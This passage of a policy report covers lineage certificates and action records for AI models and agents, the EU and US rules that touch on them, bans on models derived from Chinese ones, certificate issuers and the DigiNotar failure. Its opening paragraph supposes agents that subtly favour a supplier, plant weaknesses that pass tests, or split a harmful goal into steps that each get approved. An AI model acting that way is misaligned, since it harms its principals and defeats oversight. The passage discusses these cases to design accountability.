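These methods work for conditions that can be written down in advance, but many harms are hard to describe that way. A purchasing agent might slightly favour one supplier across thousands of reasonable orders. A coding agent might add a subtle weakness that passes every test the policy requires. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can split a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps, all of which the hub would approve. Knowing an action's origin doesn't prevent such harm either. But once someone discovers that a model behaves this way, lineage certificates and action records let others find what else it did and stop using it.

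Sometimes a verifier can judge an action by little besides its origin. An online shop can't list everything a malicious bot might do, but it can recognise agents that someone has vetted, so Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* makes checking the agent's signature the merchant's primary task. But as Otsuka and colleagues note, provenance cannot show why an agent acts as it does or whether it is following its principal's intent.

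Judging the action still requires judging where the evidence came from. The hub's only evidence that the goods arrived is a statement signed by the warehouse system. The method replaces trust in one agent with trust in several independent sources, which is usually an improvement because an attacker would have to deceive or compromise more systems.

The bank should therefore refuse any payment that breaks a written condition, whatever its origin, and use origin to decide how closely to examine the rest. Suppose an invoice has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad if it comes with a complete record from an approved model, and a 1 per cent chance if it comes from an unknown model. Under the illustrative calculation above, the bank would pay the first at once and hold the second for a person to review.

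## Who requires these records, who issues them and what they cost

So far, the firm and its bank have kept these records voluntarily. As of December 2026, European and US rules require parts of them, but mostly for other kinds of systems. None of the rules below requires a signed lineage certificate or a legitimacy reference for each action.

| Rule | Applies from | Closest requirement to a lineage or action record |
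|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Names of parent models and of models that generated training data |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Event logs, and documentation of third-party models and training data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | SBOM of at least the top-level components |
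| US General Services Administration's AI clause | 19 October 2026 | Subcontractors' attestations, and terms on origin and foreign control |

### Logs and documentation under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lives. The company that sells such a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The seller must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. Under Annex IV, this documentation must cover any pre-trained systems from third parties, how the seller modified them, and where the training data came from. A lineage certificate contains much of the same information, but the Act doesn't require a hash of each model, and the documentation is for regulators rather than customers.

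Article 12 of the EU AI Act has no general requirement to log who authorised an action. The nearest provision covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The logs of these systems must record who verified each result.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the two new dates. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause. It lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses affected. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the payment agent would probably remain outside these rules even after 2027.

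Article 53 of the EU AI Act probably already applies to the publisher of the agent's base model. It requires publishers of general-purpose models to release a summary of their training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's template for the summary has fields for any model that the publisher modified and any model on the market whose outputs it used as training data. The summary is the closest thing to a lineage record that these laws require, though it identifies models by name instead of by hash and nobody has to sign it.

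Few fine-tuned models need such a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the publisher's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The firm's fine-tuning on old invoices would use far less.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format. They don't have to publish it, but regulators can demand it. The Act doesn't specify a separate field for the model from which an AI model was derived. The SBOM only has to cover top-level components, while CISA now recommends listing all components, so a manufacturer could comply without listing what its libraries depend on.

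### US federal purchasing

From 2022, US federal agencies had to obtain a signed form from software producers about how the producers developed their products. On the form, producers stated whether they tracked the origin of their own code and of third-party components. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement in memorandum M-26-05 and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form or a software bill of materials (SBOM).

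The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, has written a clause for AI purchases. An early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It is unclear whether that would include a Chinese model that a US company had fine-tuned.

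The final clause covers language models that process government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors show compliance through terms in their subcontracts, subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks. Contractors don't have to pass the terms on origin and foreign control down to suppliers of what the clause calls a "fully open model", whose training code and data are public. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, notes that this exception doesn't cover what the clause calls an "open-weight model", whose training code and data are not public.

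The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made. But it depends on how much the publisher disclosed, and none of the new definitions Wiley lists covers a model derived from another. GSA issued the clause as an immediate deviation from its regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen had spent seven months investigating why US companies adopt these models, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into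 other products without disclosing its origin.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, a standard for where models are sourced from, and a ban on China-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

Suppose the firm in the payment example wants to sell its invoice agent to a US agency subject to such a bar. If the base model's publisher had really built it from Alibaba's Qwen instead of training it from scratch, the agency would need to know whether the firm's model still counted as China-developed. A label giving the publisher's country would not help. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that such labels can hide the models a product depends on.

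A broad definition of descent is already in force for one company. In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Read literally, those words could cover an accounting program that contains no model but whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Agencies can request exceptions. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) describes third-party uses as a major tracking challenge.

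### Fine-tunes, merges and training on outputs

A ban could instead cover every model derived from a listed model's weights, however many times they were later changed. This would include renamed copies, quantised versions and fine-tunes. One advantage is that an auditor can test for this by comparing weights.

Merges are harder to classify. Developers can usually merge only models that share a base, so a merge that includes a descendant of Qwen normally consists entirely of Qwen's descendants, and the bar would cover it. But a Chinese company might fine-tune Meta's Llama, and a US developer might then give that version a 10 per cent share in a merge of Llama models. If the bar applied only above 25 per cent, developers could keep the share just below that, or merge repeatedly until it fell from 50 per cent to 25 and then 12.5. If the bar applied to any share, one small contribution would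 exclude the model and all its descendants. The second rule is easier to enforce, and an agency could grant exceptions for models it had tested.

A weight test can miss that a model was trained on another model's outputs. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published versions of Llama, an American model, that it had fine-tuned on text generated by its own R1 model. A weight test would trace these versions to Llama, although they learned much of their reasoning from R1. If a US company did the same fine-tuning, neither the weights nor the developer's nationality would show a Chinese connection.

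Training on outputs also goes in the other direction. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of training on outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If training on outputs were enough to establish descent, Alibaba's Qwen would count as partly American. A workable bar would therefore have to apply to any model with a listed ancestor, even if it had other ancestors too. It would also have to exempt accidental exposure, since public web pages contain text from many models and no developer can identify all of it.

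For these reasons, a bar should be based on a model's weights, and contractors should separately disclose any model they deliberately used to generate training data. This would leave a gap, because some traits can pass from one model to another through generated data. For sensitive work, an agency could partly close the gap by refusing products whose disclosures name a listed model, but it would have to rely on the developer to disclose honestly.

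| Model offered to the agency | Barred under a weights rule? | Evidence the contractor could give |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy of a listed model | Yes | A hash comparison |
| Quantised or fine-tuned version | Yes | A weight test against the listed model |
| Merge that includes a descendant | Yes, unless the rule sets a minimum share | A signed list of parents, and an estimate of their shares |
| US base fine-tuned on a listed model's outputs | No, but the contractor must disclose it | A weight test for the base, and training records for the outputs |
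| New model trained on a listed model's outputs | No, but the contractor must disclose it | Training records |
| Closed model from an outside service | Depends on its weights | The service's attestation, or an auditor's test on its premises |

The firm has to prove that its model has no listed ancestor. It could give the agency its lineage certificate, an auditor's comparison with every listed model, and the publisher's training logs and early checkpoints. The comparison alone would not be enough, because such comparisons can miss a parent. But the publisher may refuse to share its logs and checkpoints, and the firm cannot force it to.

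The White House is considering a milder rule that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It would apply to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen. The rule would need the same definition of descent, but a company that made a mistake would face an embarrassing correction rather than lose a contract.

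### Five possible issuers

An agency that accepts lineage certificates has to decide whose signature counts.

| Issuer | Incentives | Liability | Effect of an error or a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the facts, but gains by hiding an awkward parent | Contract and fraud law | False records for its models and their descendants |
| Serving provider | Sees what it loads, but saves money by substituting | Contract with its customers | False execution records for all its customers |
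| Independent auditor | Needs a good reputation, but the developer usually pays | Contract, often with a cap | Doubt about every model it examined |
| Industry registry | Wants many members, some of them rivals of the applicant | Usually little, under its own terms | Doubt about every registered model |
| State | Wants security, but may also favour domestic companies | Limited, though courts can review its decisions | Sellers have no other issuer to turn to |

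The developer has to sign the records of its own training and fine-tuning. In US federal contracts, the False Claims Act gives it a reason to be careful. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An honest mistake doesn't count, so a contractor that repeats a publisher's false claim in good faith is probably safe. This protects small companies but gives them little reason to check what publishers tell them.

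The serving provider can vouch for what it loaded but not for the model's history. An auditor is the best issuer for test results, as long as the developer can't choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Lineage auditors could work the same way, with developers paying into a common fund that assigns the auditor.

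The EU's eIDAS regulation is a precedent for stricter liability. If a "qualified" issuer of electronic certificates causes damage, courts presume it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Applying this rule to lineage auditors would encourage careful work, but it would also raise prices and might drive out small auditors.

A registry or a state could run the list of certificates without vouching for their contents. The state has to define descent and enforce that definition. If it also issued the certificates, a seller it wrongly refused would have to ask the same body to correct the mistake.

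### The failure of DigiNotar

Web browsers have relied on outside issuers, called certificate authorities, since the 1990s, and each browser comes with a list of the authorities it trusts. In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one that covered every address under google.com.

DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. In late August, an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Google had programmed Chrome to recognise the keys of Google's own sites, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that the false certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Whoever held the certificate could have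 read those users' email.

Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt within a month. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar's certificates for public services, so it had to take over the company's systems and replace the certificates.

DigiNotar was a small company, but browsers let any trusted authority vouch for any website, so its failure endangered Google's users. Verifiers of lineage certificates can avoid this risk by limiting each signer to its own part of the record. The firm's key should be valid for statements about the firm's fine-tuning but not about Meta's training runs.

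DigiNotar also kept quiet for weeks, and the website owners could not search for certificates issued in their names. Public certificate logs later made that possible, and since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them. A public log of lineage certificates would similarly let Meta see that a stranger had signed a statement in its name.

The hardest problem was removing an issuer that others depended on. If one registry had certified every model in federal use, an agency that stopped trusting it would have to halt all of them or keep accepting certificates it doubted. Agencies should require evidence from two issuers, such as the developer and an auditor, for important systems, so that they can replace one while relying on the other.

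### Costs for small and open-source developers

There seems to be no published measurement of what lineage records cost. The nearest figure is the European Commission's 2021 estimate for all the AI Act's high-risk duties. For an average system priced at 170,000 euros, the Commission expected compliance to cost a supplier 6,000 to 7,000 euros and verification another 3,000 to 7,500 euros, or 5 to 9 per cent of the price in total. A small company may sell the system only once, so it may not be able to spread this cost over many sales as a large company can.

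Computing and storage are a small part of the cost. Signing a model takes seconds, and if each action record takes 10 kilobytes, the firm's 10,000 payments a year fill 100 megabytes. The expensive parts are outside audits and the staff time to reconstruct a history that nobody wrote down. Much of this expense is avoidable if the training software writes the record while it runs.

Open-source publishers complain instead that they can't meet duties written for contractors. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on GSA's June draft. NVIDIA argued that the draft's terms would exclude open models from government work, because their publishers have no relationship with the government and never handle its data. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to being responsible for models it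 doesn't control. The PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

GSA conceded part of this in the final clause, which passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. NVIDIA had proposed much the same, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A bar on Chinese models would reverse that principle because it would depend on who made the model. The burden should fairly fall on the company that sells to the government, because it gets the revenue and chooses the model. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach. It exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product remains responsible for the product.

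Even so, a contractor may respond by avoiding any open model with incomplete records, as most have. More than 230 companies signed a July letter urging the government to protect open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports a similar appeal in December from the Business Software Alliance, which cites lower costs. These companies have a commercial interest in cheap models, but the concern is reasonable. A government could reduce the harm by paying for tests of the most popular open models and publishing the results, so that each contractor didn't have to repeat them.

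### Trade secrets, power and paperwork

Developers treat their training data and methods as trade secrets. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In a lineage record, a dataset's contents can stay secret if the developer publishes a hash and shows the data only to an auditor. But developers should not be able to withhold a parent model's name from the agency that enforces a ban, because they could evade the ban by doing so.

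Issuers could also abuse their position. A registry run by large AI companies might delay a rival's certificate, and a state might refuse one to a developer it disliked. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would help, as would letting sellers choose among several accredited auditors. But some sellers will then look for the most lenient auditor, so the accreditor should re-examine a random sample of the models each auditor has audited.

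The best-supported objection is that companies will comply only on paper. The interviews with nine companies about their security practices found that SBOMs were rarely delivered and almost never used. DigiNotar had passed its outside audits. GSA's clause relies on contract terms, attestations and records of due diligence, all of which a contractor can produce without examining a model. But it also reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors", which might include the model's origin.

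Random tests would make false paperwork riskier. Suppose an agency tests the weights of 5 per cent of the models it buys each year, and the test detects 90 per cent of false statements. A contractor that lies about one model has a 4.5 per cent chance of being caught that year. If the lie would save it 100,000 euros, the penalty has to exceed about 2.2 million euros (100,000 ÷ 0.045) for lying to lose money on average. If the agency tested half the models, a penalty of about 222,000 euros would be enough. Each comparison takes a few minutes of computing, so testing half the models is affordable if the contract gives the agency or its auditor access to the weights.
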